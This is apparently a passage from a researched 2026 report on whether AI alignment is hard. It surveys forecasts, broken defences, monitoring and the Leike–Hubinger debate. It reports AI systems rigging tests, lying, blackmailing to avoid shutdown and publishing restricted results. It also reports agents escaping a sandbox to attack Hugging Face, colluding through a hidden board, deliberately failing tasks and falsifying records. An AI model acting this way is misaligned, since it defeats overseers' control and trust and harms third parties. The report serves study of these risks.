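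Survey participants also estimated the chance that each of OpenAI's risk ratings would rise during the year. At the time, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. Participants gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April, so nobody could score that forecast.

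In the weapons question, a model could reach the high rating by giving someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. Epoch AI found that many forecasters had focused on another way to reach that rating, helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. The forecasters were probably right that this would be hard, but they underestimated how much a model could help a novice. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk.

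Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Evidently, people can take the long-term danger of AI seriously and still underestimate a near-term danger.

The three errors together are only moderate evidence of a bias. If the forecasts had been calibrated and independent, all three ratings would have risen about 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65). They were not really independent, because one generation of better models could raise several ratings at once. OpenAI also decided the ratings itself. The ratings measured how dangerous the models' abilities were, not how hard it was to build safeguards, so a rise meant only that safeguards had more to prevent.

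However, participants overestimated public concern. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it at vast scale to work out how to align more capable systems.

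In its announcement, OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and acknowledged that it might fail. It defined success as producing evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. But it gave no probability of success, so readers could not tell whether the company thought its chance was 20% or 80%.

The team lasted ten months and produced some research, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

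That month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* reported that the team had never come close to receiving its share. Half a dozen sources said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Fortune also reported that the company had never made clear how it would calculate the 20% or spread it over the four years. The sources are unnamed, but Leike's public complaint supports part of their account.

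OpenAI's four-year target for solving alignment runs until July 2027, so it is technically unresolved. If nobody has solved the problem by then, that won't be a clear case of researchers underestimating it, because OpenAI never carried out the project they had planned. Suppose the team's leaders had privately given themselves a 40% chance of success with the promised computing power and 10% without it. A failure without the computing power would be almost no evidence about whether 40% was too high.

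The episode is more informative about a different kind of forecast, namely whether OpenAI would keep funding the plan. Someone deciding in 2023 whether to rely on the plan needed that probability as well as the probability that the research would work. If there was a 50% chance that the company would keep its promise, the overall chance of success in this example was 25%, not 40%. A difficulty estimate that assumes full support can be technically sound and still mislead the people who depend on it.

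### Interpretability by 2027

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

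These two statements are compatible, because the 2027 goal is less demanding and people can set a goal for earlier than they expect to meet it. But quoting only the first would make Amodei sound much more confident than he was. He had a reason to aim early, since he thought extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready for them.

The goal remains unresolved in October 2026, and it will be hard to judge whether it has been met. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Nobody has a complete list of model problems, so nobody can check whether a tool finds most of them. In a stricter version, one team would plant faults in 100 models and another team would search for them. The second team would succeed if it found at least 51 and raised few false alarms.

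Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had run a small test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. The result was encouraging, but the test involved one planted fault in one model, and the successful teams did not rely on interpretability alone. A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should use interpretability as one of several defences.

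In 2023, AI researchers were doubtful about a related question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 912 of them whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The median answer was "unlikely" (a 10–40% probability), and only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not. Both this forecast and Amodei's could come true, because the researchers were judging what ordinary users would be able to learn, not what a developer's specialists might detect.

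### A capability target for comparison

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a goal of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026, and warned that the company might totally fail to meet it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people still needed to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

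Comparing OpenAI's research intern goal with its Superalignment goal gives some evidence that AI companies meet their capability targets and miss their safety targets, but the two goals also differed in other ways. The research intern was due in under a year, and OpenAI could judge the result itself. Superalignment had four years to solve a problem for which nobody had a method, and it needed to persuade outsiders that it had succeeded.

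The Superalignment plan depended on an automated researcher, and OpenAI now aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, less than a year after the Superalignment team's deadline. If OpenAI succeeds, it will still have to find out whether it can trust such a system to do alignment research.

### Defences that failed on re-testing

Researchers who publish a defence against hostile inputs usually report how well it held up in their own tests. In effect, they forecast that it will hold up when other people test it. Few areas of AI safety have so many claims that others have since checked.

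*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten methods for detecting altered images and defeated all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted for 2018, and reported defeating six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 of the defences selected for the study. The pattern continued with language models when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) got past 12 recent defences, most of them with attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

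In total, 42 of the 44 defences (95%) failed at least partly, but that rate is probably too high for defences in general. Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in breaking such defences, worked on all four studies, and researchers may choose targets they expect to break. The 2018 group is the fairest sample, because the conference had selected the papers and the study covered every defence of a certain type. Seven of the nine defences in that group (78%) failed at least partly.

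In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a standard set of tests on more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points, though most were still somewhat robust.

The errors tend to be optimistic partly because of how testing works. A developer who tries 1,000 hostile inputs and finds 20 that succeed has shown that the defence can fail in at least 20 ways. A later tester can find more failures but can't undo those 20, so the measured robustness against the strongest known test can fall but not rise. Even an honest and careful developer's first figure is therefore likely to be too high. The winner's curse adds to this bias. Researchers prefer to publish the defence that did best in their own tests, and sometimes it did best only because those tests happened to miss its weaknesses.

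Some defences have done better. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a safeguard for Claude, and none found a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a revised version to a week of public testing, and four people got past all eight levels. It would have been wrong to forecast either that the safeguard would fail at once or that it would never fail.

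### What researchers say when asked

The main survey of AI researchers suggests that most do not think alignment is easy, which weakens the case for widespread underestimation. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They gave some respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and asked how hard this problem was compared with other problems in AI. Of those who answered, 36% chose "harder" and 21% chose "much harder".

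More than half also called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have thought that useful work would have to wait for more advanced systems, or that the problem was too hard for extra effort to help much, and either view would be consistent with their other answers. About 70% did say that society should give a higher priority to safety research in the broad sense, which included work on interpretability and policy.

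A comparative rating cannot show whether people underestimate the problem. A researcher could rate alignment as much harder than image recognition and still expect a solution 50 years too early. Grace and colleagues also warned that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. The answers were unstable even across two questions about nearly the same event. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116.

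In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience how well they knew the ideas behind AI safety. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many had never heard of basic safety concepts or had only heard the name. This was the case for 58% with scalable oversight and 63% with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like self-preservation.

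In Field's survey, people who knew more about AI safety research were less likely to think AI would be easy to control. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some doubts about AI risk come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already think AI will be hard to control are also more likely to read about how to control it. When Field gave participants short passages to read, including one by Russell, their opinions barely changed. This result doesn't support his explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, since a few minutes of reading may not be enough to change anyone's mind. The sample was also small, and only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied.

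AI Impacts, the research project that runs the larger survey, collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose much less, from about 16% to 18%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

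These risk estimates depend on more than how hard alignment is. A researcher might think that the technical problem is easy but that companies will neglect it, and so give a high probability of disaster. Still, the date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042 in the new answers, which suggests less time for safety work. Portfolio also notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

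### Forecasts and outcomes

The table gives signed errors in percentage points and counts an event that happened as 100%. A negative error means forecasters expected too little progress on a capability benchmark, or too little danger on a risk rating. A positive error on robustness means they expected too much safety progress. Targets published without a probability have no signed error, even when the result is known.

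All four scored forecasts of robustness and danger were too optimistic, but four is a small sample, and three of them depend on OpenAI's ratings in a single year. The table also omits specific warnings that proved wrong, such as one from 2025 that Leike has since withdrawn.

| Forecast or target | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steinhardt's contest, June 2022** | | | |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 |
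| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 |
| Robustness on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 |
| **AI Digest survey, end of 2025** | | | |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% | −20 |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | 60% | Happened | −40 |
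| OpenAI raises its weapons risk rating | 30% | Happened | −70 |
| OpenAI raises its autonomy risk rating | 65% | Happened | −35 |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk rating | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | None |
| **Targets and long-range forecasts** | | | |
| OpenAI's research intern by September 2026 | No probability | Met, according to OpenAI | None |
| Superalignment by July 2027 | No probability | Unresolved; team dissolved in May 2024 | None |
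| Interpretability detects most model problems by 2027 | No probability | Unresolved | None |
| Users can know an AI system's true reasons in 2028 | 10–40% | Unresolved | None |

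## Does the good behaviour of current models show that alignment is easier than feared?

Early in 2025 Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, wrote a memo to his new colleagues because the latest AI models were making him nervous. By January 2026 he thought the memo "didn't age well". His essay *Alignment is not solved* (2026) explains why he had become more optimistic about alignment than ever before. Two months earlier his colleague Evan Hubinger had argued that alignment could still prove as hard as the Apollo programme. Both thought the same models behaved well, but they disagreed about how much one can infer from that about more capable models.

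### How behaviour improved in 2025

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. As companies began to use far more reinforcement learning, some researchers feared that it would produce models that pursue their own goals and hide them.

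The first models trained this way gave Leike reasons to worry. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often rigged the tests for the programs it wrote, and OpenAI's o3 frequently lied. In test scenarios, most such models would blackmail people to prevent a shutdown. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were more deceptive than any previous model, though Anthropic fixed most of this before release.

Leike's main evidence of improvement comes from automated auditing. One AI model sets up a scenario, such as a job as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then grades the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models got better around the same time, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

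Leike calls the measure very imperfect. One worry is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, because a model with this ability might behave well only during tests. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one set of training data was causing much of this awareness and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. If earlier good behaviour had mostly depended on recognising tests, the model should have misbehaved more. Leike concludes that evaluation awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

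He was most impressed by how little work the fixes took. To stop the blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic added some example answers, practice tasks and artificial data for the system that scores the model's answers. This behaviour fell to essentially zero in every model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. A problem that people can fix like this is at the "steam engine" level on Chris Olah's scale of difficulty.

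### Leike's plan for the hard part

Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what a model did, and he doesn't claim that these fixes would work on a superintelligence. Researchers rely on that understanding when they write training examples, review transcripts and judge whether a fix worked. He expects that once models act in ways people can't follow, the work will feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

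His team also made little progress on tasks that are both hard and "fuzzy", such as deciding which research idea is worth pursuing. Such tasks have no answer key and require judgment. The team focused its scalable oversight research on these tasks for much of 2025 and doesn't really know why its methods failed to help.

Leike is optimistic anyway because he thinks people only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could check its work, because alignment research is their own field. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of the same ability could too.

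By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. To them, 75 to 90 people with the tools were worth about as much as 100 without, so the tools multiplied each person's output by roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The tools were useful but far from replacing the researchers, although the models have improved a great deal since the poll.

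Even if automated researchers could solve the problem, they might not do so in time. Suppose human researchers would need 50 years, and automated ones work ten times as fast. The automated researchers would still need five years, and a company might build a superintelligence in three. Leike acknowledges this risk. He says AI has begun to speed up its own development, which may leave little time for alignment work.

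### Why Hubinger was not reassured

Hubinger is as positive about current models as Leike is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those a typical person would reach. He also expects developers to succeed at removing bad behaviour that they can detect, but he worries about behaviour they can't check.

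Suppose a company checks every expense claim under £100 and none above it. After a year, nobody cheats on small claims. The company can't tell from this whether its staff are honest or have learned which claims it checks. Hubinger thinks evidence about AI models has the same limit. Developers have corrected models where they could see the fault, but they need to know how models will act where they can't.

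How much the good news of 2025 should change someone's mind depends on what they think a hard alignment problem would have looked like that year. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and thinks the improvements Leike describes had a 90% chance of appearing if alignment is easy. If they think the alternative is that alignment becomes hard only once people can no longer check a model's work, the improvements were still likely in that case, say 75%, because people could check the work in 2025. They should then move from 50% to only 55% in favour of "easy". But if they think a hard problem would have caused visible trouble by now, so that the improvements had only a 30% chance, they should move to 75%. People who agree about every test result can therefore disagree about what to conclude.

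Hubinger describes three ways a model could become dangerously misaligned. The first is that pre-training alone produces a model with goals of its own. He and his co-authors argued in 2023 that this was unlikely, because training a model only to predict text should produce a predictor, and he thinks later models have supported that argument.

The second involves personas, the characters a model learns to imitate from human writing. Reinforcement learning may accidentally strengthen a bad one. Bad personas have been easy to spot so far. A model that blackmails an engineer, for example, resembles a science fiction villain and usually writes out its reasons in readable text. Hubinger expects bad personas to become harder to spot as models become more capable, because training will favour more capable personas, and these will be better at hiding bad intentions.

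Hubinger is most worried about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Money, influence and staying in operation help with almost any such task, so the training would reward a model for seeking them. With enough of this training, a model might develop long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to act as its developers want, so that they don't change those goals. Training could no longer correct the goals, because the model would earn the same high scores as one with good goals. Hubinger thought developers had done very little such training by November 2025, but were clearly heading towards it.

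| Route to misalignment | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | Chance in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a bad persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Training on long real-world tasks | 20–25% | No new figure |
| At least one, if independent and the missing figures are unchanged | 32–43% | 29–39% |

The last row, which is not Hubinger's own estimate, shows how little the good news changes the total if the other two risks stay the same. He had never attributed much of the risk to pre-training, so he could be largely right about it without becoming much more hopeful overall.

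A weakness of his position is that it is hard to refute. It puts most of the danger at a stage that developers haven't reached, so good behaviour before that stage can hardly count against it. But he did lower an estimate when the evidence went against it, and he wants researchers to study long-task training now, in models small enough to be safe.

A post from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risks of misaligned AI, gives a reason why the hidden part of the problem might grow. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies, of which developers can detect 90, and each round of training removes half of the detectable ones. After three rounds, about 11 detectable tendencies and all 10 undetectable ones remain. Detected misbehaviour has fallen by 88% and total misbehaviour by 79%, but nearly half of the remaining tendencies are now undetectable. The post argues that new bad tendencies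 keep appearing and that only the undetectable ones accumulate. How fast they accumulate depends on how often new ones arise, which nobody has measured.

Hubinger supports Leike's plan to automate alignment research, but he thinks people will still have much of the hard work to do when the hard problems arrive, and may have to solve some of those problems before they can trust the automated researcher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. That figure can't be compared directly with the ones in the table, because a catastrophic alignment problem might not cause extinction, or might take more than ten years to occur. The article also quoted Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI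 who had just joined its board. He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they built without more robust alignment.

### Researchers who became much less worried

Some researchers are much more optimistic than Leike. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left his AI safety job in December 2025. He told the AI news publication Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work (*No, alignment isn't solved*).

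On the classic account of AI risk, developers train a system hard on an imperfect measure of what they want, and it ends up valuing something else. Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that companies have trained their models harder and harder, but the models have become better at doing what developers intend.

Garriga-Alonso thinks many famous examples of bad behaviour are misunderstandings. In one experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, a model acting as a stock trader received a tip about a secret merger. Its manager had told it how much everyone was counting on it, and it made the illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso reads this as a subordinate guessing what the boss wants. Such behaviour almost disappeared when the instructions strongly discouraged it, and occurred nearly every time when they strongly encouraged it.

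He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal workings. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He had expected it to learn to fool the detector, but it didn't. He adds that current models usually write out their reasoning, and nobody has found one planning to take over the world.

Garriga-Alonso's title overstates his confidence. He writes that he isn't fully convinced and that today's tools will "probably" suffice. On his page for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, he calls alignment "basically solved" for current models but says future ones still pose a risk. This position is closer to Hubinger's than the title suggests, although they disagree about how large the remaining risk is.

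David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made the largest revision. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Transformer reports that current models are more aligned than he expected, and that he is hopeful about using trusted models to monitor stronger ones.

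The revision is striking because he had been so worried before, but one person changing his mind is weak evidence about the problem itself. His old estimate was at least five times as high as his new one, so he was too pessimistic then, is too optimistic now, or both, and nobody can check which.

### Did the early pessimists get it wrong?

Optimists also cite older predictions that now look wrong. In 2019, leading researchers still debated whether people could ever get an AI system to understand human values. AlphaGo Zero, one of the best-known systems of the time, had mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values that way. Language models then learned to understand those values well from human writing. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Nicholas Decker argues that people writing about AI risk in the 2000s imagined a single self-contained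 program, failed to anticipate machine learning, and so tried to align a technology that didn't exist.

These failed predictions should reduce our confidence in the theories behind them, and they are evidence that some people overestimated the problem. They are weaker evidence that alignment is easy. A model that understands human values may still not act on them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. And if people in the 2000s couldn't foresee how today's AI would work, people today may be just as wrong about the systems that come next, including whether today's methods will keep working on them.

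Many researchers used to think that people would have only one chance to get alignment right. Garriga-Alonso thinks they can learn from many failed attempts, because each new model is only slightly better than the last and none will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. Each trusted model could then help align its successor. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default?*, his opponent replied that there may be only one chance and that current methods are too weak to scale.

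Gradual progress helps only if people notice a failure before it spreads. A misaligned model could cause lasting harm without seizing power. If developers relied on it to build the next model, it could pass on its goals, and each later model would be harder to check.

Lower estimates of the risk can also depend on how much people do to reduce it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, told Transformer that scalable oversight had worked better than he expected. He has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only with international cooperation and heavy investment in safety. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the standards for nuclear reactors.

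### Improving, but fast enough?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, agrees in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also become better aligned. But he thinks their alignment is not improving as quickly as the stakes are rising, and he lists dishonesty, cheating on tasks and weak resistance to hostile inputs as unsolved problems. The graphs are "fake" because he drew them from intuition rather than data.

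A model can become safer per task and still do more total harm because it is used more. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a month and break an important rule once in every 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a month. A year later they break it only once in every 100,000 tasks, but they carry out 100 million tasks a month, so they break it 1,000 times a month.

Barak is most encouraged that models have shown little sign of scheming or of colluding with each other. This lets developers use one model to monitor another, and keep improving alignment where humans can no longer supervise reliably. He warns that if models did start to scheme, people would struggle even to measure their alignment, let alone improve it. He also expects alignment research to need many rounds of experiments, and disagrees that AI can simply take it over from here. He points out that companies will keep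 using AI for riskier work in the meantime.

Greenblatt disagrees with Leike, Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso that current models behave well. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he says that current models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this more on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check. If he is right, models already behave worse where their work is harder to check, which is a much milder form of the pattern Hubinger fears. Greenblatt is describing his own experience, though, and some of what he sees may be due to a lack of skill rather than dishonesty.

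### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when staff began to use a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it also misbehaved in ways that none of OpenAI's earlier tests had caught.

In one case, the model was told to share some results only inside the company, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it and used the method. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to a problem. Earlier models had usually given up when they reached a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

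OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was forgetting its instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious problems over the next several weeks.

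Leike could fairly count this as a success, because people noticed a fault, found part of the cause and fixed it without a new theory of alignment. But the fault appeared when a model began to work for longer, and the existing tests missed it, which is roughly what Hubinger would expect. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much more serious failure became public the same month. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed the following week that its models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported at the time that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their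 test.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, but they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheating. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

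Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she instead describes agents that deliberately failed their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small, easily noticed trials, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

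The incident counts against Garriga-Alonso's claim that models behave once they know what people want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent that noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task. It carried on because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. But a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes the case of another agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

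Leike's argument is less directly affected, because his evidence came mostly from testing Anthropic's released models one at a time, while the model mainly responsible here was an internal OpenAI research model working in a large group. But he also cited OpenAI's improvement in 2025 as good news, and anyone who extended that trend into the summer of 2026 would have been badly surprised.

The incident also falls short of what Hubinger fears most. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators did not report any long-term plan to gain power. Some agents did join the attack to get passwords or computing infrastructure, so they were already seeking resources as a step towards another goal. But they wrote down their reasons where people could read them afterwards, so in that respect researchers still had an easier version of the problem.

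Being able to read a model's reasoning helps only if someone reads it in time. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. People could have checked the behaviour that caused the harm in this case.

Cotra thinks the incident was far worse than any earlier one made public. Compared with the cheating known six months before, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, so the figure conveys her alarm more than a probability. Her other prediction is easier to check. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. One commenter preferred the simpler explanation that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Both could be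 right, since an agent that tries hard enough to complete a task may have reasons to hide.

### Were the safeguards switched off?

In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), the political commentator Richard Hanania says most of the alarming AI incidents are like crash tests of cars whose seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes have been removed. He thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these incidents, as if they had concluded from the damage to the dummies that cars are inherently unsafe.

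He has a point about what the public faces when using a finished product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirmed that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". Developers have to test dangerous abilities this way, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every hacking task. A count of failures in such tests would greatly overstate how often customers see them.

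Hanania's seatbelt comparison works less well as an argument that alignment is easy. An aligned model should respect the limits of its task even without other safeguards. If it stays within them only because those safeguards stop it, its developers have contained it, which is valuable, but they haven't aligned it. The tests asked the agents to attack practice targets, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do.

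His reply also doesn't cover every case. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved both in tests and while staff were using it for ordinary work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that, according to researchers, better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Hanania also argues that the dangers of a technology usually become clear early, as they did when cars and aeroplanes killed people soon after their invention. This is reasonable evidence against risks that today's models could already pose, but it has little bearing on a risk that arises only when a model is capable enough to hide its goals.

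### What would tell the two views apart?

Leike and Hubinger both expect misbehaviour on the usual tests to keep falling, and both expect incidents that people notice, understand and fix. More of either would therefore do little to show which of them is right. Researchers need situations in which the two would make different predictions.

Researchers could test whether good behaviour extends to work that overseers can't check by giving a model tasks that only specialists can judge. Non-specialists would correct the model's behaviour until they saw few faults, and specialists would then grade the same work. Suppose the non-specialists see the rate of misleading answers fall from 20% to 2%. If the specialists also find about 2%, good behaviour has spread to work that the overseers couldn't check, as Leike's plan requires. If the specialists still find 15%, the model has mostly reduced the faults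 that non-specialists could detect.

Researchers could also study the long-task training that worries Hubinger before companies rely on it. He suggests doing this with "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a known fault. His estimate of 20–25% would look too low if small models trained to run a simulated business for months started to hoard resources and hide it, and the usual fixes only taught them to hide it better. The estimate would look too high if a modest amount of extra training removed the problem even in unfamiliar situations.

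Real incidents can help too, if someone investigates them thoroughly enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. If developers can trace a fault to one bad training run and remove it by changing that run, it is an engineering problem, but a fault that returns in a new form after each fix is more worrying. These questions could not be answered in the July investigation because the agreement with OpenAI did not cover safeguards or planned fixes.

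Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks in *The Hugging Face Incident* whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get what they wanted. Researchers could test this in a closed simulation with invented people. If agents cheated a computer program but refused to deceive a person, that would give the optimists some support. Signs that models were covertly helping each other evade monitoring would be strong evidence against the optimists' view and against Barak's best piece of news.

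None of these tests could prove that a model is safe everywhere. Großmann cites mathematical results showing that a finite number of observations can't generally certify a system's behaviour across unlimited situations. He also warns that almost any bad outcome can be called misalignment afterwards if nobody has stated the intended behaviour beforehand. Both sides could reduce that problem by publishing their predictions before the specialists grade the answers. For example, Leike might predict that the specialists will find 3% of the answers misleading, and Hubinger 12%. The result would show how far off each prediction was and in which direction.

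## Can safety measurements make progress look greater than it is?

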